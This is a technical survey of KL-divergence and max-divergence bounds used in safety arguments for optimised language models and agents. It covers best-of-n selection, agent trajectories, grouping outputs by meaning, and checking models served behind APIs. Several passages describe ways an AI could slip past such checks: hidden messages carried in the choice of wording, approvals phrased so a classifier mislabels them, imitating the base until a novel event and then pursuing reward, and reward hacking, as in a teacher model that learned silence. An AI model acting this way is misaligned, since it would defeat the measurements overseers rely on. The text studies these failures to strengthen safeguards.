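Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, studied why a developer might prefer the soft version. They sampled a small language model's answers to prompts from a safety test set and used another model's judgement as the true quality. When the scorer was weak, quality under plain best-of-n fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

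If scores lie between 0 and R, they prove that

KL(P||Q) ≤ ln( n / (1 + (n−1) e^(−βR)) ).

The same expression limits the max-divergence, because a candidate is most likely to be selected when it scores R and all the others score 0, and n times that probability is the fraction inside the logarithm. With n = 16 and βR = 1, the bound is 0.90 nats. As β grows, the bound rises toward ln n and eventually exceeds the limit for independent draws, ln n − (n−1)/n.

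The bound depends only on the range of scores, so it is the same whether high scores are common or rare under the base. In October 2026, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, published one that uses the scores themselves:

1. Draw n candidates from the base and compute their selection probabilities λ₁, …, λₙ.
2. Compute Σ λᵢ ln(nλᵢ), which is the KL divergence of the selection probabilities from equal ones.
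3. Repeat with new candidates and average the results.

The method is called self-normalised because it divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so it works without the constant that would turn the scores into true density ratios. Sanz-Alonso had earlier used the same quantity to measure how uneven importance weights are.

With β fixed, the output distribution approaches a limit as n grows, which is the base reweighted by e^(βr). Phan and colleagues prove that the KL of the system with n candidates never exceeds the KL of this limit. On average, their estimate is at least the KL with n candidates and less than the limiting KL plus ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the limiting KL is 2 nats, the estimate averages less than 2.69 nats even with a million candidates, while the bound from counting draws would be 12.8 nats.

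The proof that the estimate is high enough compares the soft selector with one that draws candidates the same way but picks evenly among them. Each selector's trace consists of the candidates and the chosen position, and the KL between the two traces is the expected value of the estimate. The trace determines the output, and picking evenly returns an ordinary base output. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the soft selector's output distribution and the base distribution is therefore at most the expected estimate.

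For example, suppose the base is equally likely to return a good or a bad output, the good one has three times the weight of the bad one, and n is 2. Half the time the two candidates are the same and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the selection probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4 and the estimate is 0.131, so the average estimate is 0.065 nats. The system returns the good output 62.5 per cent of the time, so its actual KL is 0.032. As n grows, the actual KL approaches 0.131.

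Phan and colleagues also compared the estimate with accurate reference values. In a test with 1,000 possible outputs and n = 64, the KL was about 1.895 nats, the expected estimate was 1.969 and the limiting KL was 1.994. An estimate based on the number of draws would be 3.17. The estimate can exceed the limiting KL, and in a smaller test it reached 0.603 against 0.559. They found no excess above 0.15 nats and suspect that ln 2 is more than necessary.

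A developer has to estimate the expected value from a finite number of repetitions. In these tests, 16 repetitions usually gave a reliable upper bound and 64 came very close to the expected value. To guarantee a bound on KL for one prompt with high confidence, the developer can add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies without any assumption about the base because every repetition gives a number between 0 and ln n. For n = 16 and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.53 nats with 64 repetitions and 0.13 with 1,000.

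### Where counting fails

All these bounds assume that every candidate is drawn from the base distribution. A search may use earlier scores to decide when to stop or which branch to extend, but not to change the distribution it draws from. Suppose the base distribution Q is uniform over the million six-digit codes, and a score reports how many digits are correct. A search that starts from one draw and changes a digit at a time, keeping each improvement, finds the right code within about 60 attempts. It always returns that code, so its KL is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, while the bound for selecting among 60 draws from Q is ln 60, or 4.1 nats. The same problem arises when a language model reads its earlier answer and the score before it writes a revision, because the revision doesn't come from the base's distribution for the original prompt.

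Gradient updates to the model also break the assumption. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on outputs chosen by best-of-n, and several research groups train models to imitate best-of-n so that users need only one draw. As with Carey's imitation network, the bound for best-of-n does not carry over to the trained model. Training the scorer does not affect the bounds, because they hold for any score.

The candidates may also come from a generator G that differs from the declared base, for instance because the host uses another sampling setting. The log ratio is then

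log P(x)/Q(x) = log P(x)/G(x) + log G(x)/Q(x),

so the max-divergence is at most ln n plus the max-divergence of G from Q. The second term can dominate. If G is the declared base with top-p set to 0.9, truncation can add up to about 53 nats over 500 tokens, while best-of-100 adds only 4.6.

n has to include every draw that could have influenced the result. An engineer who runs best-of-100 ten times and keeps the best answer has chosen among 1,000 draws, which raises the limit on the ratio from 100 to 1,000. A customer who regenerates an answer 20 times and uses the one they like adds up to 3.0 nats to its divergence. A provider who redraws the seed until it likes the output is running best-of-n without reporting n.

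## Agents acting in a random environment

A booking assistant sends a request to a website, reads the reply and decides what to do next. Its output is a trajectory, the whole sequence of actions and responses. The probabilities of the website's responses are unknown, but the divergence between two agents' trajectories may still be computable because those probabilities cancel.

### Why the environment's probabilities cancel

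Let h be the history before an action, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far. The optimised agent takes action a with probability P(a|h), and the environment then gives response o with probability E(o|h, a). The probability of a trajectory is the product of these factors over all steps:

P(trajectory) = P(a₁|h₁) × E(o₁|h₁, a₁) × P(a₂|h₂) × E(o₂|h₂, a₂) × …

For the base agent in the same environment, Q replaces P and the E factors stay the same. They cancel in the ratio, which leaves

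log (P(trajectory)/Q(trajectory)) = Σ log (P(a|h)/Q(a|h)), summed over the steps.

The trajectory KL equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between the optimised and base agents' action distributions, at the histories the optimised agent reaches. The environment's probabilities cancel because both agents act in the same environment. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) uses this cancellation for controllers whose movements are partly random. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove the equality for a setting that covers conversations and tool use, where the environment's response is a user's reply or the result of a software call.

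An average KL of 0.02 nats per step over 200 steps gives a trajectory KL of 4 nats, which limits harm only loosely. If the base causes a particular harm in one run in a million, a trajectory KL of 4 nats allows the agent to cause it in up to about 34 per cent of runs.

The sum of the action divergences is exact for KL. For divergences that obey the triangle inequality, such as total variation distance, *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves only that the action divergences give an upper bound.

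### Measuring it

Nobody has to run the base agent in the environment. The procedure is:

1. Run the optimised agent and store the history before each of its actions.
2. Give each stored history to the base model and read off its action probabilities.
3. Compute the exact KL between the two action distributions at each history, token by token if the actions are texts.
4. Add up the values along each run, and average the totals over runs.

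The sum should include only tokens that the agent wrote. A transcript also contains users' messages and tool results, and the two models assign probabilities to those too. Including them would also measure how differently the models predict that text, which has no bearing on how they act.

The environment's randomness still makes the estimate noisy, because it determines which histories the agent reaches. Suppose a trading agent departs from its base by 1 nat in ordinary markets and by 31 nats in a crash, and one run in ten contains a crash. The average is 4 nats, but the standard deviation of a single run is 9 nats, so 100 runs give a standard error of 0.9 nats. If a simulator can trigger crashes on demand, the developer can run both cases separately and weight the results by 0.9 and 0.1, which removes the noise from how often crashes happen to occur.

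Branching from stored states also reduces variance. Suppose nine-tenths of the variance arises in the last 10 of 200 steps. Continuing each run ten times from its state at step 190 takes 290 steps instead of 200 and cuts the variance to 19 per cent of its original value. Independent full runs would need over 1,000 steps for the same precision. The ten continuations share their first 190 steps, so they don't count as ten independent runs. Branching requires an environment that the developer can restore, which rules out most live websites and all human users.

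More runs do not remove the problem of rare, large log ratios. Enforcing a limit at every step avoids it, because a cap of 0.02 nats per step, applied at every possible history, guarantees a total of at most 4 nats over 200 steps.

### When the cancellation fails

When the base acts in a simulator and the agent acts in the real world, the environment factors differ, so their log ratio stays in the sum, as in the formula that *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives for two processes with different dynamics. If a tool fails 1 per cent of the time in the simulator and 3 per cent of the time in reality, each call adds 0.013 nats to the KL, or 2.6 nats over 200 calls. If the real tool can return an error message that the simulator never produces, the KL is infinite.

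Developers can avoid the extra term by defining the base distribution as that of the base agent acting in the real world, and querying that agent on real histories. But if all the evidence that the base is safe comes from the simulator, the extra term still belongs in the safety argument.

An environment's response probabilities cancel from the likelihood ratio between two agents if its responses depend only on the history, which includes the agents' actions. This fails when responses also depend on something outside the history that differs between the agents, such as an account's reputation or a label naming the model. For example, a customer may trust the same message more when it comes from a verified account. The two response distributions then differ after identical histories, and when the responses come from people, nobody can compute the difference. Running both agents under the same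 account and label makes the probabilities cancel again.

Testing each step separately can miss divergence when the agent has hidden memory. Suppose the base chooses A or B at random at each of ten steps, while the optimised agent flips a coin once and repeats that choice at every step. A tester who presents each step without the agent's memory sees A half the time and measures zero divergence. The true divergence over all ten steps is 9 × ln 2, or 6.2 nats.

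If the developer logs the memory and treats it as part of the trace, the sum becomes an upper bound. In the example, if the base also flips a coin at the start but ignores it, the trace KL is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an exact account of such gaps for agents that use a diffusion process to choose each action. The KL over all variables, including hidden ones, equals the KL over the executed actions plus two terms that are never negative. One term comes from the hidden variables and the other from the states, because two agents can produce the same sequences of actions in response to different events. For example, a trader who buys after prices rise and one who buys after they fall may both buy on half of all days.

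Memory that lasts from one task to the next extends the trajectory. The sum then has to start when the memory was last empty.

**The agents have different tools.** If only the optimised agent can run code, the base gives probability zero to any trajectory that includes running code, and the KL is infinite. Giving the base the same tool makes the KL finite, but testers then have to establish that the base is safe with the tool. If only the base has the tool, the KL is finite but can be large. For example, if the base uses the tool in 10 per cent of its steps and the optimised agent otherwise acts the same, each step adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, which comes to 21 nats over 200 steps.

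### Actions, states and outcomes

A small divergence between actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a simulated system that gives insulin to diabetes patients and whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One optimised controller's action probabilities stayed close to those of its base, and it usually gave slightly less insulin. These small changes accumulated until typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

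One paper proposes comparing agents' occupancy measures instead of the divergence between their actions. An agent's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or each state-action pair, with later steps usually counting for less. The paper also proves that a penalty on the average action divergence per step cannot guarantee an improvement on the base, for any choice of divergence or scaling. In the proof, an agent stays in one state until it takes a rare action that moves it permanently to a worse one. The optimised agent takes this action twice as often as the base.

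The three kinds of divergence can be compared in a 200-step version of this example, where the base has a 1 per cent chance of taking the irreversible action at each step and the optimised agent has a 2 per cent chance.

| Quantity | Base | Optimised agent | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, average per step | | | 0.001 |
| Actions, total over the trajectory | | | 0.19 |
| Share of time in the worse state | 57% | 75% | 0.08 |
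| Chance of ending in the worse state | 87% | 98% | 0.09 |

If the rates were a hundred times smaller and the run a hundred times longer, the average per step would fall to about 0.00001 nats, while the other three figures would barely change. A fixed penalty on the average therefore becomes too weak over a long enough run. A penalty on the trajectory total avoids this problem, provided the per-step values are summed and not averaged.

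The trajectory KL is an upper bound on both the KL between final states and the KL between states at a randomly chosen step. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because each of those states is a summary of the trajectory. Either KL can be much smaller than the trajectory KL. Suppose the base does 20 errands in a uniformly random order, the optimised agent always uses the same order, and the order doesn't affect the final outcome. The trajectory KL is then ln(20!), or about 42 nats, while the KL between final outcomes is zero.

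Which distribution to compare depends on the harm. Final outcomes omit anything the agent did and then reversed, such as copying a private file and deleting the copy. Occupancy, the share of time spent in each state, can omit the order of events. An agent that emails a stranger and then reads a confidential file may have the same occupancy as one that reads the file first, but only the second can leak the contents in the email.

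The trajectory KL is also the easiest to measure. Estimating the divergence between outcomes from samples also requires runs of the base, and usually requires grouping outcomes by meaning. Occupancy divergence has no closed formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two agents' states apart. Such an estimate shares the weaknesses of other classifier estimates, and for example tends to be too low when the agents are far apart.

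Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when a language model writes one answer to a prompt, the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the action KLs, because every unfinished text can arise in only one way. They expect the two to differ once developers train models on conversations and tool use.

### Does limiting occupancy work better?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on action distributions with penalties on occupancy measures in four environments where the two differ, choosing the best penalty weight for each. Occupancy penalties did better in all four. In the insulin task, the base policy scored −72.6 on patient health and an agent trained without a penalty scored −599. An agent with an action KL penalty scored −73.4, far better than the unpenalised agent but no better than the base policy. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures gave −47.6, close to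 the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true objective.

The chi-squared penalty also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one over the base's own states and actions. If the optimised agent never goes where the base never goes, its gain in true reward is at least

(gain in flawed reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r,

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base. With r = 0.8, a gain of 1 in the flawed reward and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees no improvement.

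Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, refine this method by training against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation. They report better worst-case results than the original method in five environments. They note that in states the base never visits, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be. Their method also depends on accurate occupancy estimates, which are hardest to obtain in states the base rarely visits.

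In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any weight on a divergence penalty would rank an agent trained on the true reward above both the safe base and an agent that exploited the flawed reward. They used four small grid games, two divergences and two ways of turning learned values into action probabilities, with ten training runs for each of the 16 combinations. In 9 combinations, no run had a suitable weight. Good behaviour was sometimes as far from the base as bad behaviour, and no divergence penalty can separate the two when that happens. They were promoting a rival method. Their base had also trained in a version of each game without the exploit, so other bases might give different results.

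Even a small KL divergence of any of these kinds can allow a very large average score. Suppose the base scores above a million in one run out of a billion, and the optimised agent does so in one run out of 100,000. The KL is about 0.00008 nats, but the average score rises by about 10 or more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the base's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average score at any KL above zero. The two reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They add that KL between occupancy measures has the same weakness. For losses, this weakness means that a KL limit restricts how often they occur but does not cap the average loss. A max-divergence limit does cap it, as in the quantilizer's guarantee.

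### Planners whose action probabilities are unavailable

The procedure above requires the optimised agent's action probabilities, which a planner may not have. In model predictive path integral control, a method for robots and other continuous tasks, the planner generates many random variations on a current plan, simulates them, and moves the plan towards those with the highest scores. After several rounds, it draws a plan from a normal distribution centred on the result, executes only the first action, and plans again. The planner's probability of taking a given action is therefore an average over every way the random search could have gone.

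Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, need these probabilities to keep a learned policy near such a planner. Because querying the planner takes a lot of computation, they use stored results of earlier searches or train a network to approximate the probabilities. This works for training and improved performance on difficult control tasks. But as a measurement it has the same defect as Carey's imitation network, because the approximation can miss actions the planner takes.

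Several methods from earlier sections still apply. Counting works if the planner chooses among complete plans drawn from the base. Choosing among 100 of them moves the distribution at most 4.6 nats from the base. If the planner draws 100 new plans before every action, the bound grows to 921 nats over 200 steps. Counting doesn't work for path integral control, because each round of its search draws variations on the best plans so far instead of new plans from the base.

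A developer can compute a trace bound from the logs alone. At each step, the developer records the mean and width of the final normal distribution and computes its KL from the base's action distribution. The average of this KL over searches is at least the true KL for that step. It equals the KL, measured on the search and action together, from a hypothetical base that runs the same search, ignores the result and acts as usual. Considering only the action discards the search, which cannot increase the KL.

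Suppose the base draws a one-dimensional action from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The planner's final distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its mean varies from search to search around the base's mean, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The trace bound is 1.85 nats per step, while the true KL is 0.70. The 1.15-nat gap comes from the search's randomness, since each search's final distribution is much narrower than the average over searches. If the planner executes its best plan without adding noise, the bound is infinite.

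The developer can tighten the bound with AIDE's method, repeating the search from the same history to supply the guessed traces. With enough repetitions, the example's estimate approaches 0.70. But path integral control usually starts each search from the previous plan, which is a form of hidden memory, so the developer must also guess that plan for each repetition.

If a planner writes a complete plan and follows it without changes, the environment responds only after the planner has made all its choices. The KL divergence between the two systems' plans is then an upper bound on the KL divergence between the outcomes, provided that the environment responds to a given plan in the same way whichever system produced it. Someone who has only sampled plans from both systems can estimate the divergence between the plans by training a classifier to tell them apart, but this estimate comes without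 a guarantee of its accuracy.

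## Divergence in wording and divergence in meaning

Suppose a base language model reviewing a doubtful expense claim approves it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise rejects it, with 1,000 equally likely wordings for each verdict. One optimised system approves the claim as often as the base does but always words each verdict the same way. Its KL divergence from the base is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, although only the wording has changed. Another system always approves the claim, with the same variety of wording as the base, and its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Any limit on KL divergence that permits the harmless change in wording therefore also permits the harmful change in verdicts.

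### Grouping outputs into classes

A developer can avoid this problem by sorting outputs into classes by meaning. The probability of a class c is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs, and the chain rule splits the divergence in two:

KL between outputs = KL between classes + average over c from P of KL(P(x|c)||Q(x|c)).

The last term measures the change in wording within each class. A class is a summary of an output, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence between the class distributions is at most the token-level divergence.

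| System | KL between outputs, nats | KL between classes, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Base's verdicts, one fixed wording for each | 6.9 | 0 |
| Always approves, usual wordings | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Always approves, one fixed wording | 11.5 | 4.6 |

The class divergence is enough for a safety argument if all outputs in a class are equally likely to cause the harm. Suppose an approval causes the harm with some small probability, and the harm's overall rate under the base is one in a million. The first system's max-divergence between outputs is 6.9 nats, which by itself would allow a rate of one in a thousand. But its class divergence is zero, so the rate is still one in a million.

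The argument fails if wording matters. An optimised model could send a hidden message through its choice among the 1,000 wordings, or phrase its approvals so persuasively that nobody checks them. Classes can also be too broad. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, told a language model to group answers that recommend the same treatment or the same class of drug, even if they differ in detail. Recommendations for two drugs of the same class could then count as one answer, although one drug might be dangerous for a particular patient. That grouping suited the study, which aimed to measure a model's uncertainty, but a safety argument about prescriptions would need finer classes.

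### Clustering by mutual entailment

A model provides a probability for each text but not for each meaning, and no program can list every way of expressing a meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore estimated the probabilities of meanings from samples:

1. Draw several answers to a question, typically ten.
2. Have a smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compare the answers in pairs. Each answer comes with its question, because "Paris" alone does not state anything.
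3. Put two answers in the same class if each implies the other.
4. Add up the probabilities in each class and compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which they call semantic entropy.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, the entropy over texts is 0.94 nats. The entropy over meanings is only 0.33 nats, because the first two answers mean the same thing and are counted together.

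Semantic entropy describes one model, so it is not a divergence. *CoE* (2026) notes that it misses disagreement between models that are each confident of a different answer. If the base always answers "Paris" and the optimised model always answers "Rome", both have zero semantic entropy, but the KL divergence between their distributions over classes is infinite. To measure the divergence, a developer can sort samples from both models into the same classes and compare the frequencies. This takes far more samples than estimating semantic entropy. In the expense example, ten answers from the base would contain no approval about 90 per cent of the time.

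Frequencies are also safer here than the probability weights in step 4. Some versions of semantic entropy adjust each text's probability for its length, so that long answers don't look uncertain just because they are long. The adjusted numbers no longer estimate how often the model expresses a meaning, which is the quantity needed to compute a divergence.

Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment judgements against 300 hand-labelled answers and found that they were 92.7 per cent accurate on trivia questions and 95.5 per cent accurate on questions about a given passage. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested whether semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 per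 cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for entropy over texts. This result shows that the classes capture something useful about meaning, but not whether their probabilities are accurate.

### What clustering errors do to the divergence

Mutual entailment often separates answers that a person would treat as equivalent. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model sometimes said that a television service launched in 1998 and sometimes on 1 October 1998. The method put these in different classes and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives similar cases, in which two correct answers were put in different classes because one added a harmless detail or gave the same facts in another order.

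For a safety argument, splitting one meaning across several classes is a less serious mistake than merging different meanings into one class. Splitting gives a divergence between the value for the correct classes and the token-level value, so an upper bound on it can still be used to bound the harm. Merging can lower the divergence below the correct value and hide the change that matters.

Random classification errors also lower the measured divergence, because random relabelling is a form of data processing. Suppose a classifier randomly mislabels 5 per cent of outputs in the expense example. The base then appears to approve 5.9 per cent of the time and the optimised system 95 per cent, so the measured divergence is 2.5 nats instead of 4.6. With two classes and this error rate, the measured divergence cannot exceed 2.65 nats, even if the base approves only once in a million draws.

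Systematic classifier errors can be worse. If the optimised model learns to phrase approvals so that the classifier labels them as rejections, the measured divergence could be close to zero. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method does not protect against a model that deceives.

To save time, Kuhn and colleagues' grouping procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each existing class. A may match B, and B may match C, without A matching C, so the classes can depend on the order in which the program reads the answers. A developer should shuffle the outputs of P and Q together, because reading all of P's first could produce a spurious difference between them. The developer should also fix the classes on one set of samples and count frequencies on another. Otherwise, a procedure that creates enough small classes can separate any two finite samples, even from identical systems.

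### Embedding-based scores

A program can also group texts by the distance between their embeddings, without judging entailment. *MAUVE* (2021) does this to compare machine-written text with human text. It embeds both samples with a separate language model, clusters all the embeddings together, and calculates what share of each sample falls in each cluster. It then compares each set of shares with mixtures of the two, which keeps the KL divergences finite, and combines the results over many mixing proportions into one score. The score is highest when the two sets of shares are identical.

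MAUVE therefore summarises how far two distributions over clusters differ in both directions. When the two distributions are mixed in equal proportions, the average of MAUVE's two KL divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so MAUVE is just as unsuitable for limiting harm. A rare behaviour may not even get its own cluster. If 10,000 texts fall into 500 clusters, the average cluster holds 20 texts, and a behaviour that occurs in only five of the 10,000 could easily end up inside a larger cluster.

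*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared embedding clusters with groupings made by people. On three measures of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, the embedding method scored 0.60 to 0.88. Mutual entailment scored 0.61 to 0.89 with a specialised entailment model and 0.71 to 0.86 with a general language model as the judge. No method did best on every measure. Embeddings tend to make the more dangerous error of treating opposite meanings as similar, since "approve the claim" and "do not approve the claim" share a topic and most of their words and may end up close together.

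Other methods use graded similarity instead of classes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which can represent two answers as related but not equivalent. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but leaves no class probabilities to compare, so the argument from class divergence to harm does not directly apply.

### Long answers, programs and plans

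Two long answers may agree on only some of their claims. Farquhar and colleagues found that asking a model to rewrite a sentence of a biography often produced a sentence on a different subject, such as the person's family instead of their profession. They instead broke each biography into factual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. On 150 hand-labelled claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

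Checking claims one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the base recommends bleach for a cleaning job half the time and ammonia the other half, never both. The optimised system recommends both half the time and neither the other half. Each product appears in half the answers from either system, so the divergence for each claim is zero. But mixing the two releases toxic gas, and the divergence between complete answers is infinite because the base never recommends both.

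Some newer methods are designed for longer texts, but they make clustering errors of their own. *SeSE* (2025) links each long answer to the short claims it supports, and reports that the family of entailment models Kuhn and colleagues used for short answers is poor at finding these links. *AGSC* (2026) splits answers into sentences and groups the sentences by theme, and a sentence can belong partly to several themes. The grouping becomes unstable when the boundaries between themes are unclear.

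General language models are more flexible judges, but they need checking too. *Calibrated?* used GPT-5-mini to group answers, and the researchers inspected 50 random clusters to confirm that the answers within each were similar. This check can reveal wrongly merged answers, which are the right error to look for in a safety argument. Even if all 50 were sound, up to 5.8 per cent of all clusters could still be mixed, with 95 per cent confidence. The researchers also note that a set of answers may have several valid groupings, so two careful evaluators could report different divergences for the same system.

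Programs allow a stricter definition of meaning. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups programs by behaviour, so programs that behave the same fall into one class even if their text differs. It determines behaviour by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs. An agent's plans could be grouped the same way, by outcome instead of by action, if a simulator can determine their effects. The grouping then depends on which effects the developer records. If the comparison leaves out network traffic, two programs that return the same answer would count as equivalent even if one also sent the user's data elsewhere.

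### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

Every divergence so far is measured relative to Q, which is often a model of human text. A system can be close to that model but far from the people the model imitates. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable optimiser would tend to exploit this gap.

Their theory uses an idealised base, a predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen. It gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more, and updates the weights as evidence arrives. The argument then runs as follows:

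1. Take any program that fits the human record so far. Build a second one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then pursues high reward by any means.
2. The two programs have made the same predictions up to now, so no amount of past data favours the first.
3. The second program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a few other details. Call this Δ.
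4. Once the event happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's weight is on reward-seeking behaviour. An optimiser that adopts this behaviour is therefore at most Δ bits from the base.

If Δ is 100 bits, the KL divergence is at most 69 nats, however long the agent goes on acting. The agent can imitate the base until a suitable event occurs and use its KL budget then. The inequality in step 4 holds for every sequence of actions, so it also bounds the max-divergence, and switching from KL to max-divergence doesn't remove the problem.

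More training data helps very little. Once an event has happened it is no longer new, so the optimiser needs a slightly more complex one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

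Their experiment with Mixtral, in which a teacher rewarded for cheerful replies learned to say nothing, tested part of this argument. They trained three policies with a 20-nat budget and four with a 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little. The 20-nat policies also switched from double to single line spacing, which used part of the budget only once and fitted more rewarded turns into the transcript. The 10-nat budget was too small for that switch or for guaranteeing silence, but the policies used most of it to make silence more likely. GPT-3.5-turbo, asked to compare transcripts, preferred the base to the 20-nat policy 88.7 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat policy 84.7 per cent of the time. These judgements are weaker evidence than the transcripts because a language model made them.

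Cohen and colleagues note that the ideal predictor is not a realistic learning algorithm. They also note that the experiment shows an optimiser steering an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely produce, but not that the highest-reward policies are generally simple. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but it was simple for reasons unrelated to that.

They propose a more cautious base. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is in the set, the cautious base never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so any KL limit relative to the cautious base also holds relative to them. Nobody knows how to compute this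 base efficiently, so they could not test it. They say it could also limit superhuman performance and would sometimes have to interrupt people to ask for help.

The paper appeared at a conference on uncertainty in AI in 2025, and readers discussed it on the online forum LessWrong, under a post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues. One commenter argued that if a system can extrapolate its past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another disagreed, because someone can sensibly reward a cure for malaria without being able to imagine the steps that led to it. The malaria example supports the view that rewards extrapolate to more situations than imitation does, but it doesn't show that an imitator must fail in the way the theorem describes.

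A further comment suggested penalising KL at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of the whole text. The divergence between summaries is at most the token-level divergence, so a summary penalty has an effect only if its limit is tighter. Suppose the base produces a mostly silent teacher once in 22,000 conversations. A 10-nat limit on outputs allows the optimised system to produce one every time. Adding a 1-nat limit on a summary that records only whether the teacher was mostly silent reduces this to at most about 14 per cent of conversations, and leaves the rest of the 10 nats for changes in wording. This works only if the developer knows in advance to record silence.

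## Testing a model behind an API

Customers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt and returns text, sometimes with a few probabilities. A provider may measure its model's divergence from the base and then serve something else, such as a copy that costs less to run, a version fine-tuned since the measurement, or the same model with a hidden instruction. The measurement then does not apply to the customer's answers. To check, a verifier can compare P, the distribution that the API samples from, with a reference Q, which may be the declared base or the published weights of the model that the provider claims to serve.

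### What a few log-probabilities show

Suppose an API reports that its most likely next token has probability 0.9, and the reference gives that token 0.5. Pooling all the other tokens leaves two categories, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under P and 0.5 each under Q. The KL divergence between them is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the full next-token distributions is at least 0.37 nats. Each extra token that the API reports can raise this bound but never lower it. If the API also reports a second token with probability 0.09, and the reference gives that token 0.01, the bound rises to 0.69 nats. By the chain rule, the sum of these bounds over the tokens of a text, averaged over texts sampled from the API, is a lower bound on the KL divergence between the distributions over whole texts.

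The same numbers give no useful upper bound. If the API puts its remaining 0.1 of probability on a single token that has probability 10^-12 under the reference, the divergence is 3.1 nats. If that token has zero probability under the reference, the divergence is infinite. A verifier with the reference weights can calculate the worst case from the smallest probability in Q, but a bound of 3 nats per token is far too loose for an answer of any length.

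Some APIs report only the log-probability of each token they chose. These values add up to log P(x) for the whole answer. A verifier with the reference weights can compute log Q(x) and average log P(x) − log Q(x) over many answers, which gives the plain Monte Carlo estimate of KL(P‖Q). However, the provider could report false values. Reported log-probabilities are also usually computed at temperature 1, so they don't reflect the effect of a lower temperature or top-p on the answer.

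Many APIs return no probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) sent a request to every endpoint (one model at one provider) on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens.

### Estimating probabilities by repeating the prompt

When an API returns only text, a verifier can send the same prompt many times and count how often each word begins the response. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) used such counts to test whether a given model wrote a text. With 1,000 samples, the test did nearly as well as with exact probabilities in most settings, though some settings may need more samples.

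Counts also give a lower bound on the divergence. If the top token appears in 900 of 1,000 answers, its probability is at least 0.88 with 95 per cent confidence. Against a reference probability of 0.5, the bound is 0.33 nats, slightly below the 0.37 nats obtained from the observed frequency of 0.9.

Rare tokens take many more requests to measure. Seeing a token of probability p at least once, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3/p requests, and estimating p with a standard error of 10 per cent of p takes about 100/p. That is 3,000 and 100,000 requests for a token with probability one in a thousand, and 3 million and 100 million for one in a million. At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues use ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens), 100,000 requests with a 1,000-token prompt cost about $300 and measure only one position in one answer.

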